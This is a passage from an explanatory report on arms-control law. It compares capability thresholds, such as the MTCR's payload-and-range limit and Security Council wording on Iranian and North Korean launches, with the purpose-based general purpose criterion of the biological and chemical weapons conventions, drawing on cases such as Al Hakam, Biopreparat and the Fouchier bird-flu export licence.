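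There is little evidence yet on who is right. On 20 August 2026 President Trump issued *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), which gave the State and Commerce Departments until 18 December to update export controls so that American companies can sell more launch technology to allies and partners. After its publication, Wilson wrote that the detailed regulations companies follow had hardly changed since the earlier announcements.

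The treatment of drones has moved further from the original rule. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating large drones that fly slower than 800 km an hour as Category II, which freed them from the presumption of denial. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

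The capability test has an old gap. The MTCR exempts crewed aircraft, although many fighters can carry a nuclear bomb much further than 300 km, but it covers drones with the same reach. Some experts fear that a buyer could convert a large drone into a cruise missile, though the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that two studies by RAND, an American research institute, played down that risk.

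The original limit remains in place for now. In August 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its controls on smaller drones, raising one threshold from 30 minutes of flying time to three hours. It kept the stricter controls on any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, according to *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

The United States also still groups space launchers with missiles when it wants warning of a launch. That same month it joined 40 other countries in asking all states to give at least 24 hours' notice before firing an intercontinental missile, a submarine-launched missile or a space launcher, according to *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A country that sees a large rocket rising has only minutes to decide whether it is under attack, so it wants advance notice of every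 such launch.

### Three wordings in the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has also had to choose between purpose and capability. In 2006 it demanded that North Korea launch no more ballistic missiles. In April 2009 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket and announced that it had put a communications satellite into orbit, so it could claim that it had not launched a missile. Two months later, after a North Korean nuclear test, the Council adopted resolution 1874, which forbids "any launch using ballistic missile technology". A North Korean satellite launch now breaks the rule even if the satellite is genuine.

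The Council used different words for Iran, and the wording changed between 2010 and 2015.

| Resolution | Country | What it covers | Force | Effect on a satellite launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 (2009) | North Korea | "any launch using ballistic missile technology" | Demand | Forbidden |
| 1929 (2010) | Iran | Missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using ballistic missile technology | "shall not" | Forbidden if the launcher uses that technology |
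| 2231 (2015) | Iran | Missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including launches using "such" technology | "called upon" | Disputed |

In the MTCR's Annex, the choice among these phrases can change which parts are covered. A part is "capable of" a use if it is suitable for that use, even if nobody has adapted it, so any memory circuit built to military specifications is capable of working in a guidance system. A part is "designed or modified" for a use if its development gave it properties that fit it for that use. It may also have other uses, as when a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile works with other corrosive fluids. A part is "specially designed" for a use only if it has no other use. Resolution 2231 did not adopt these definitions, and its phrase "designed to be capable" could have more than one of these meanings.

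Resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. France, Germany and the United Kingdom's *Letter dated 10 August 2021* (2021) quotes the resolution's passage on missiles, which was to last eight years at most. The passage called on Iran to observe the limits but did not require it to, so ignoring them would not clearly break an obligation.

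### The dispute over Simorgh

On 27 July 2017 Iran launched a Simorgh, a rocket it describes as a satellite launcher. Two days later France, Germany, Britain and the United States declared the launch inconsistent with resolution 2231. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran* (2017) explains that space launchers use technology closely related to that of intercontinental missiles.

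On 2 August the American ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, made the case in more detail in a letter to the Security Council on behalf of the four governments. Her central claim, quoted in an Associated Press report carried by Rudaw, was that Simorgh would have the payload capacity to carry a nuclear warhead "if configured as a ballistic missile". In that configuration its range would exceed 300 km, according to an AFP report reposted in Human Rights Voices' *US, Europeans push UN for action* (2017). Haley called the launch "threatening and provocative", according to PRI's *US, Europeans push UN for action over Iran rocket launch* (2017). The United States also imposed sanctions on six companies that it linked to Iran's missile programme.

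The four governments were in effect applying the MTCR's test, which is based on the rocket's best configuration, regardless of what Iran used it for. That test would have fitted resolution 1929, which used the words "capable of". Under resolution 2231, they also needed to show that Iran had designed Simorgh to have this capability. They could argue that Iranian engineers, like any engineers who built a rocket of that size, knew what their design could do. But if "designed" refers to the designers' aim, the letter's figures prove very little.

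Iran took the narrower reading. In its *Letter dated 23 August 2017* (2017), Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN dismissed the complaint as "neither technically correct nor legally sound". Iran has long maintained that it does not seek nuclear weapons, so by its account it could not have designed a rocket to carry them. According to RFE/RL's *U.S., European Allies Urge UN To Take Action After Iranian Rocket Launch*, Russia, which has a veto in the Security Council, also denied that the launch violated the nuclear agreement. Iran Watch's *Iran's Compliance with UNSCR 2231*, published by an American group that tracks weapons proliferation, complained that month that the UN had not responded. The Council never settled what "designed to be capable" meant, and the passage on missiles expired in October 2023.

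The older wording may now apply again. In August 2025 France, Germany and Britain accused Iran of seriously breaching the nuclear agreement and triggered a procedure in resolution 2231 that would restore the earlier resolutions after thirty days. They and the United States say resolution 1929 has been back in force since late September 2025, which would bar Iran from launching any rocket that uses ballistic missile technology. Iran, Russia and China consider the procedure invalid and argue that resolution 2231 and its restrictions ended permanently in October 2025.

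The ban on North Korean launches has been legally simpler but no easier to enforce. Hardly any government disputes that resolution 1874 forbids North Korea to launch satellites, but the country has put satellites into orbit three times since then, in 2012, 2016 and 2023. The clear wording helped the Security Council condemn the first two launches and add sanctions, but by 2023 Russia and China were blocking new measures.

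These resolutions apply a capability test only to certain countries. The Council has never objected to South Korea's launchers, though they also share a great deal of technology with missiles. It first decided which countries to worry about, based on evidence of their nuclear programmes, and only then disregarded what those countries said their rockets were for.

### How far a launcher takes a country towards a missile

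India is the clearest case of a civilian launcher being used to develop a missile. Its SLV-3 rocket, which reached orbit in 1980, could carry a satellite of only about 40 kg. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had led the project at the civilian space agency, moved to the defence research organisation in 1982 and took charge of its missile programme. In 1989 India tested Agni, a missile whose first stage used SLV-3's solid-fuel first-stage motor. Indian engineers combined this motor, the launcher's largest, with a second stage from a military missile and developed a heat shield that could bring a warhead back through the atmosphere.

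The SLV-3 case supports the MTCR's decision to ignore declared purpose. Even if India's space officials were sincere about the rocket's civilian purpose in the 1970s, its motor would still have been available when the government wanted a missile. India joined the MTCR in 2016 and now applies the rule to other countries.

Michael Elleman, a missile analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, and other specialists argued that such cases are unusual and that a satellite launcher makes a poor weapon. They gave four technical reasons:

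- **Re-entry.** A launcher leaves its payload in space. An intercontinental warhead has to survive a return through the atmosphere at around 7 km per second, which satellite launches do nothing to test.
- **Fuel.** Large liquid-fuelled launchers such as Simorgh stand on a fixed pad during long preparations that satellites can watch. An army wants a missile that it can hide and fire at short notice.
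- **Trajectory.** A launcher's upper stage often has a small engine that burns for a long time, because it has to gain speed sideways to reach orbit. A missile follows a higher arc, and a weak engine on that path wastes much of its effort fighting gravity.
- **Testing.** A space agency can wait for good weather and fix faults on the pad. An army needs a missile to work at any time, and can learn whether it does only by flying it repeatedly as a missile.

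The Soviet Union and the United States first built missiles and then turned them into space launchers. The rocket that put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957 had flown successfully as an intercontinental missile that August. North Korea's record is harder to reconcile with the fear that space launchers will become missiles. Western governments worried for years that its Unha satellite rocket would become an intercontinental missile, but the intercontinental missiles it tested in 2017 were mobile designs with a different main engine.

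But Elleman's argument is about the time and cost of conversion, not whether a rocket could carry a warhead, and parts of it depend on the type of launcher. The objection about fuel does not apply to solid-fuel rockets, which an army can store ready to fire. SLV-3 used solid fuel, and so does Ghaem-100, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to put a satellite into orbit in January 2024. An armed force that runs its own launcher programme also gains crews and test data without having to get them from civilians. The lack of re-entry tests remains an obstacle. Iran already builds re-entry vehicles for its shorter-range missiles, but these come down more slowly than an intercontinental warhead would.

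American intelligence agencies have taken a position between the two camps. In their February 2024 annual threat assessment, they judged that Iran's work on launchers, including Simorgh, would shorten the time it needed to produce an intercontinental missile if it decided to develop one. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could use its launchers to develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile by 2035 if it chose to. In both cases the agencies assessed how launchers could help Iran build a missile but left open whether it would decide to build one, much as analysts in 1972 could describe India's nuclear capability better than its plans.

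Such estimates have a mixed record. In 2010 the Pentagon estimated that, with enough foreign help, Iran could probably develop and test an intercontinental missile by 2015. Iran did not do so, but the estimate may still have been right, since Iran may have lacked the help or the desire. Conditional forecasts like this are hard to check, so a government might prefer a rule based on payload and range.

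The MTCR probably slowed some programmes as well. Karako credits it with helping to stem or reverse missile projects in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil, though he thinks it has become much less effective now that Iran and North Korea export missiles themselves. A capability test works best when the countries that agree on the threshold also make most of the goods above it.

### Satellites that can approach other satellites

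It is hard to find a capability threshold that would work for satellites. The Space Shuttle raised this difficulty during the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, and companies and governments now dock with satellites often enough for it to matter commercially. In February 2020 an American servicing vehicle, MEV-1, attached itself to an ageing communications satellite and took over its steering, extending its working life. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, towed a dead navigation satellite out of the crowded orbit where most communications satellites sit. Both craft did useful work, but either could in principle have seized someone else's working satellite.

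A capability test would have to restrict both. It would also restrict craft that inspect damaged satellites or remove debris, and probably many ordinary satellites, since any satellite that can change its orbit can collide with another. Governments could limit exports of large rockets because few countries needed them, but far more organisations want to repair, refuel and clear away satellites.

Declared purpose is no better as a basis for a rule. *Exploring Duality in Space*, a RAND study (Langeland, Agachi and colleagues, 2026), reviewed how selected countries in the Americas, Europe and Asia separate civilian from military uses of space. Most had no explicit rule, so an outsider has to piece together their approach from laws, policies and diplomatic statements, and some were deliberately ambiguous. Many of the countries put civilian and military functions on the same satellites, so a truthful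 owner would have to declare both.

*Navigating Duality in Space* (McClintock, Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), the second report from the same project, recommends that governments stop trying to sort satellites into dual-use and civilian ones. Governments would instead assume that every space system is dual-use and write rules about what satellites visibly do and what effects they have. Regulators could still consider intent, ownership and technical design, but only where these can be established definitively. The recommendation draws on workshops and a review of existing policies, and nobody has yet tested such a framework in a crisis.

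Diplomats had already begun to move in this direction. In December 2020 the UN General Assembly asked states to describe what behaviour in space they considered responsible or threatening, and a year later, in resolution 76/231, it set up a working group on norms of responsible behaviour. The group ended in 2023 without an agreed report. States have made more progress on a narrower rule. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and a number of other countries have since made the same promise. The pledge covers only the tests, which leave debris that others can detect by radar. It lets countries keep the missiles, which they could not easily separate from missile defences.

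It is harder to write a rule about close approaches than about explosions. A government could promise to announce every approach to a foreign satellite, or to keep a minimum distance unless the owner agrees, and ground-based radars and telescopes could often detect a breach. But a satellite could obey such a rule for months and break it only when it attacked. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025), in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, point out that the operator of a satellite in low orbit may have only minutes to respond to a weapon that threatens it.

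## Limits on purpose whatever the technology: biological and chemical weapons

The Missile Technology Control Regime's payload limit, which applies whatever a rocket is for, works partly because few countries need large rockets. Almost every country needs microbes and toxic chemicals for vaccines, pesticides, plastics and clean water, so the treaties on biological and chemical weapons ban these substances only when their owner cannot tie them to a permitted purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*.

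### What the treaties forbid

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt only with use, so a state could still make and store chemical weapons. In its analysis of the later chemical weapons treaty, the US government interprets its own obligations under the protocol as a ban on using chemical weapons first, because of the reservations states made to it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, covers possession as well. In its first article, reproduced in *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members promise never to make or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that "have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful work. They also give up weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents in war.

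The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 follows the same pattern. In the text published by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, Article II defines toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The "types and quantities" held must also be consistent with those purposes. The treaty permits peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical attack; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

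The chemical treaty thus makes an owner meet two conditions. A factory manager who sincerely intends to make dye, but holds far more of a nerve-agent ingredient than the dye requires, fails the second. The biological treaty's clause on agents requires only that the holding have a peaceful justification, and does not mention intention.

### Agents that did not exist when diplomats wrote the rule

Neither definition depends on a list, so neither needs amending when chemists or biologists make something new. The biological treaty covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", words that diplomats agreed before genetic engineering existed. In August 2026 the chairman of talks on the treaty pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record by the independent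 observer Richard Guthrie. Anyone who made such a virus as a weapon would break Article I as it stands.

This situation has already arisen under the chemical treaty. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. No Novichok was on the treaty's lists at the time, but the agent was still a chemical weapon because putting it on Skripal's front door served no purpose the treaty permits. Members added these agents to the lists in 2019.

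Chlorine shows why a list of controlled chemicals would not be enough even if it were always up to date. Waterworks use it by the tonne, so no government would accept a limit low enough to prevent an attack. When Syrian forces dropped ordinary industrial chlorine on towns, that use alone made it a banned weapon.

### What "types and quantities" adds

An observer learns little from a declared civilian purpose if every owner would declare one. The "types and quantities" test makes the declaration more useful, because each purpose needs particular materials in particular amounts, which an inspector can check against the storeroom and the invoices. A clinic that treats muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, uses minute doses. If it ordered enough for every clinic on the continent, an inspector could see that something was wrong without knowing the director's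 intentions.

### Al Hakam

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council set up a Special Commission to find and remove Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors visited Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, that year. Iraq said the plant was for making animal feed, and it maintained this claim for four years. The equipment could have made feed, but it could also have made many other things.

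The inspectors made progress by tracing supplies of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories culture bacteria. According to an article published by the Middle East Policy Council, the breakthrough came in late 1994, when the Commission discovered that an import office of Iraq's military industry ministry had bought 39 tons of media on behalf of the Ministry of Health. Iraq said that hospitals needed it to diagnose disease, but by its own figures they used less than 200 kg a year.

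| Growth media | Amount | Years of hospital demand, at 200 kg a year |
|---|---|---|
| Imported in the late 1980s | 39 tonnes | 195 |
| Traced by inspectors | About 22 tonnes | 110 |
| Missing | About 17 tonnes | 85 |

Growth media spoils within a few years, so buying a two-century supply would make no sense. The packaging was also unsuitable for hospital laboratories, which buy small packs because media deteriorates once opened. These imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg.

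Wright (1995) reported that when inspectors asked to see the missing growth media or the paperwork, Iraq said it had sent the media around the country for medical use and that rioters had destroyed both in 1991. The Commission did not accept this. In April 1995 it found that Iraq had obtained or sought everything it needed for biological weapons (UN Security Council, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1995). Because Iraq could not account for these items, the Commission concluded that Iraq had used at least some of them for a banned purpose.

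On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that month that Iraq had handed over information on the 17 tonnes. Iraq conceded that Al Hakam had produced biological warfare agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. In October the inspectors told the United Nations that the new information contradicted some of their own assessments. They supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

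The accounts had exposed a false declaration before any defector or confession did, but they were much less useful for finding out what Iraq still had. Experts who met in Vienna in March 1998 found Iraq's latest declaration too incomplete to reconcile what it had imported, produced and destroyed, according to extracts from their report in Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Report on Iraq BW Programme* (1998). About 2,160 kg of media remained unverified years later. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had had the materials for a large quantity of anthrax and had not accounted for them. After the invasion two months later, the American-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) found no stocks of the weapons. It suspected that Iraq meant to resume the programme one day, but found no direct evidence that it had produced anthrax after 1991 with the media it learned to make in the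 1990s.

Missing growth media therefore pointed to a hidden weapons programme in 1995, but in 2003 the gap in the records existed because officials had destroyed the evidence of an old programme without documenting it. The Commission also had powers that ordinary treaty inspectors lack, because Iraq had lost a war, the Security Council had ordered it to open its sites, sanctions punished delay, and other governments handed over trade records.

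### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain. At about the time it signed, in the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories under a civilian ministry. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and made vaccines and medicines, but it also developed biological weapons for the army.

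Visitors who saw a vaccine line were seeing real civilian work. Western governments learned the extent of the weapons work from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. When British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts described the work as defensive. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty and ordered it to stop.

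That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but the arrangement lapsed within a few years without foreign experts seeing Russia's main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has assessed that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

According to Alibek, many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had given up its biological weapons after President Nixon renounced them in 1969. It had, but nothing in the Biological Weapons Convention enabled it to prove this.

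### Disputed defence: the American projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. In the first, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomblet. In the second, a Pentagon agency built a small production plant from commercially available equipment, to learn whether others could do so unnoticed, and ran it with harmless microbes. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

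Officials said that all three were defensive and that government lawyers had approved them. Critics focused on the bomblet. The treaty makes an allowance for protective purposes in its clause on agents but not in its clause on weapons and delivery equipment. The government's defenders could answer that a test model is not "designed" for hostile use if its builders want only to measure a threat. But under that reading, another country could build the same device and give the same explanation. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual reports that members exchange to build confidence, which made its defensive explanation harder to believe.

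The dispute went back to Nixon's 1969 directive, which limited the American programme to defence but allowed research into offensive aspects where it was needed to decide on defensive measures. Defenders have good reason to do such research, because a vaccine has to protect against the strain an enemy would use, and a detector has to recognise an attack in the form an enemy would launch it. Up to a point, attackers and defenders therefore need the same organisms, equipment and trained staff.

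Quantities do not help much in judging the purpose of research, because research uses little material whatever it is for. The differences appear later, when a state has already done most of the learning and begins to build large plants, fill munitions and train soldiers to use them.

The difficulty also helps anyone who wants to make a false accusation. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons, while the United States and Ukraine said they tracked disease. In November that year Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with it, three members voted against, and ten abstained. Most governments thought the charge baseless, but the treaty has no inspectors who could have gone to the laboratories to check.

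### Two treaties with one rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and it combines the general purpose criterion with three lists of chemicals, called *schedules*, that determine which sites they inspect. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant must be declared if it produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that fall between these two groups.

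| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose criterion | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of substances | Three schedules | None |
| Declarations | Compulsory | Annual reports, which many members do not send |
| Routine inspections | Yes | None |
| If one member suspects another | It can demand an inspection at short notice | It can call a meeting or complain to the Security Council |
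| Permanent staff | About 500 | Four |

A new member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must send its first declarations within 30 days, according to *Information About the Convention* from National Authority CWC, the Indian government office that handles declarations. Inspectors then visit plants and compare records with what they find, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

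The system is weaker against a member that lies. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its air force dropped the nerve agent sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years. In the treaty's first quarter-century, no member demanded a short-notice inspection of another, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

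### The protocol that failed

Members of the biological treaty tried to add similar checks in the 1990s. Government experts first studied which methods might work, and a special conference then set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group. Two decades after the treaty took effect, a paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) listed technical questions that members had not settled, including the identity of agents and how to apply the treaty's central phrase, "types and quantities".

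The negotiators made slow progress. A draft from the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would require each state to submit a first declaration within 60 days. Both the number 60 and the word "verification" in the protocol's name were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the protocol. He argued that a determined cheat could get past its inspections, while honest members would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Supporters replied that inspections did not need to catch every cheat, because the possibility of a visit would make cheating riskier. Mahley's two objections fit the theory of Vaynman and Volpe, who expect talks to fail when inspections would not reveal enough to find weapons but would reveal too much about other activities. Six weeks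 later the New York Times reported on the secret projects, which gave other governments reason to wonder what the United States had been protecting. The companies' worry was also justified, because a drug maker's production strain can be its most valuable secret, and an inspector looking for weapons would have to ask about it.

### The talks in December 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 members, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. In 2022 they ended two decades of deadlock by creating a working group on ways to strengthen the treaty, including checks on compliance. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

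The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) recommended that another group develop compliance and verification measures, so adopting the report would not itself introduce inspections. The new group would consider on-site checks, compulsory declarations and a possible new organisation, and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft would also increase the support staff from four to seven.

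CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text by the end of August 2026. That agreement is provisional, and members won't be bound by any part of the report if they reject the whole. Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American foundation that works on weapons of mass destruction, reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested. Some countries want easier access to materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse an export.

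On 21 August the Dutch diplomat in charge of the verification passage found a compromise by following the order of Article I. According to an automatic transcript on the United Nations website, the proposed group would discuss banned activities, then agents and toxins "including quantities", then equipment and means of delivery. Members provisionally agreed to discuss types and quantities, which the special conference had called an open question 32 years earlier.

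The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He urged delegates to agree that week so that the 2027 review conference could act (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference had warned in August that the process could implode without a deal.

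### Does a purpose test work?

The best argument for a purpose test is that it does not need updating as technology changes. The 500 kg missile limit is based on a 1983 guess about the weight of a warhead, whereas Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention needed no revision for genetic engineering and needs none for viruses designed with AI. A purpose test also does not restrict honest users, and a manufacturer cannot escape it by designing a product just below a threshold.

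However, a ban can cover every future weapon and still leave most of them undetected. Chemical inspectors focus on scheduled chemicals and large plants, so before 2019 they had no routine reason to look for Novichok agents, which were not yet listed. Outdated lists don't undermine the treaty, because a substance missing from them is still illegal as a weapon. The treaty therefore gets some of the benefits of both a purpose-based ban and a list, but it needs a large inspectorate.

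A harder objection is that a purpose test needs evidence of intent. The drafters' answer was to judge purpose by the "types and quantities" held, which worked at Al Hakam. This works less well for biology than for chemistry, because microbes multiply. An army that wants a chemical arsenal needs tonnes of the chemical, while one that wants a biological arsenal can keep a small, justifiable collection and a vaccine plant until it decides to make weapons. Its holdings would look the same just before that decision and just after it.

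States also argue about which purposes are permitted. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen held more than 800 hostages. Over 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia could point to the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement. The treaty's members did not settle the question until 2021, when they voted over Russia's opposition that the exception does not cover spraying such drugs.

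The rule can also be too broad. In *Bond v. United States*, American prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover. The lover's worst injury was a burned thumb. By the treaty's logic, these were toxic chemicals used for a forbidden purpose. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover a local assault.

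Within a country, the test can be enforced without proof of a plan to attack. Since 2001, it has been a crime for an American to knowingly hold a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The police can get a warrant, seize the agent and question colleagues. Only the Security Council can order similar measures against a state, as it did against Iraq, and each permanent member can veto an order against itself.

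## When scientific research stops being exempt

Under the general purpose criterion, scientists may study a dangerous virus if the work has a peaceful justification. Export rules exempt much research without any official examining its justification, as long as it is basic science or the scientists intend to publish it. In 2012 the Dutch government refused to apply these exemptions to a paper on bird flu.

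### What the exemptions cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts technology and software from American export rules if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Research is "fundamental" if scientists ordinarily publish and share its kind of results, so applied research can qualify too. Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a paper that every journal rejects still qualifies, because its author meant to publish it. A separate exemption covers information that is already public.

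Researchers can lose the exemption by agreeing to secrecy. LBNL, a government laboratory in Berkeley, California, warns its staff that the exemption does not apply if they let a sponsor approve their publications or accept limits on the nationality of the research team.

The American policy dates from the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American science. A National Academy of Sciences panel found that universities had contributed little to Soviet gains. In 1985 Reagan issued NSDD 189, a directive that left fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and called for the government to classify any result too dangerous to share.

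The European Union also exempts public information, but its research exemption is narrower. It covers only basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not directed primarily at a practical aim. The European exemption therefore depends on what the scientists were trying to achieve, whereas the American one depends on whether they will publish.

Both approaches assume that people developing weapons or commercial products keep their results to themselves, that a government gains little by controlling facts anyone can look up, and that a paper alone rarely enables a reader to build a weapon. These assumptions fit most of physics and engineering reasonably well, but less well when the published result is itself dangerous, because the author's willingness to publish then adds to the danger.

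### The licence for a bird flu paper

By 2011 more than 500 people were known to have caught H5N1 bird flu, and about 60% of them had died, but the virus did not spread easily between humans. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether it could. Using US government funding, his team altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu studies. He announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

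When Fouchier submitted the work to the American journal Science, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended removing important details. It reversed that advice in March 2012 after a closer look at the findings. Meanwhile, the Dutch government had decided that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the manuscript abroad, because the EU's dual-use regulation listed highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and related technology.

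Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest. On 27 April 2012 the responsible minister informed parliament by letter that the licence would be granted, partly because the American board had given favourable advice (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

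The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence to publish its H5N1 findings. *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the Center's two arguments: the study was basic research because it aimed to understand how H5N1 spreads between mammals, and its methods were already in the public domain.

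On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", which took the work beyond basic research. It also held that judges should read the exceptions strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their own work is basic.

The first of these points is debatable, since experimenters often have to make something happen to learn how it happens. A physicist who builds a magnet to study superconductivity has a practical goal in the same sense. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity who followed the dispute, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the legal debate but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Both descriptions may have been sincere, since a project can have several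 aims, but the exemption covered only fundamental research.

The Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling on 22 June 2015, according to a speaker's slides from a Geneva debate that summer, published by UNODA (2021). It held that Erasmus had no case to bring because it had already received the licence, so the lower court should never have ruled. The appeal court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

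| | Haarlem, 2013 | Amsterdam, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the paper need a licence? | Yes | Not decided |
| Was the research basic? | No | Not decided |
| Who decides whether research is basic? | Not the scientist alone | Not decided |
| Result | Erasmus lost | The court annulled the 2013 ruling |

The government took the outcome to mean that its export controls remained in place, a position recorded in the Tweede Kamer's debates. Van der Bruggen thought most people involved drew the same practical lesson, that a scientist would still have to ask for a licence and that one who objected would have to sue before applying.

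### What the licence could not do

The Dutch cabinet was not fully satisfied with export licensing as a way to control research. In a letter of October 2015, two of its members wrote that the export licence was the only legal means of stopping publication, and that it applied only once the research was finished (Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2015). According to the letter, the researcher, Fouchier, encountered the requirement at a very late stage. By then he had made the virus and told an audience in Malta about it.

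The need for a licence also depended on where the journal was based and which viruses the EU regulation listed. Van der Bruggen pointed out that sending the same manuscript to a Dutch journal would formally have required no licence, even though readers around the world might have seen it within days. In 2013 Fouchier was planning similar experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9, which had already killed 43 people in China. He told CIDRAP that the ruling did not affect them because the EU regulation did not mention H7N9.

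He also warned that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits if other EU countries followed the Dutch reading. Andrew Pekosz, an American virologist, objected that export licences were meant for tangible items and were a poor fit for a manuscript. Export controls have long covered technical knowledge, which weakens Pekosz's objection, but nobody in Europe had previously treated an ordinary journal submission as an export that needed a licence.

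In the United States, Fouchier would probably not have needed a licence. In answer to a question about sending a paper to the editors of a foreign journal for review, the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) stated that the author needed no licence because they intended to publish.

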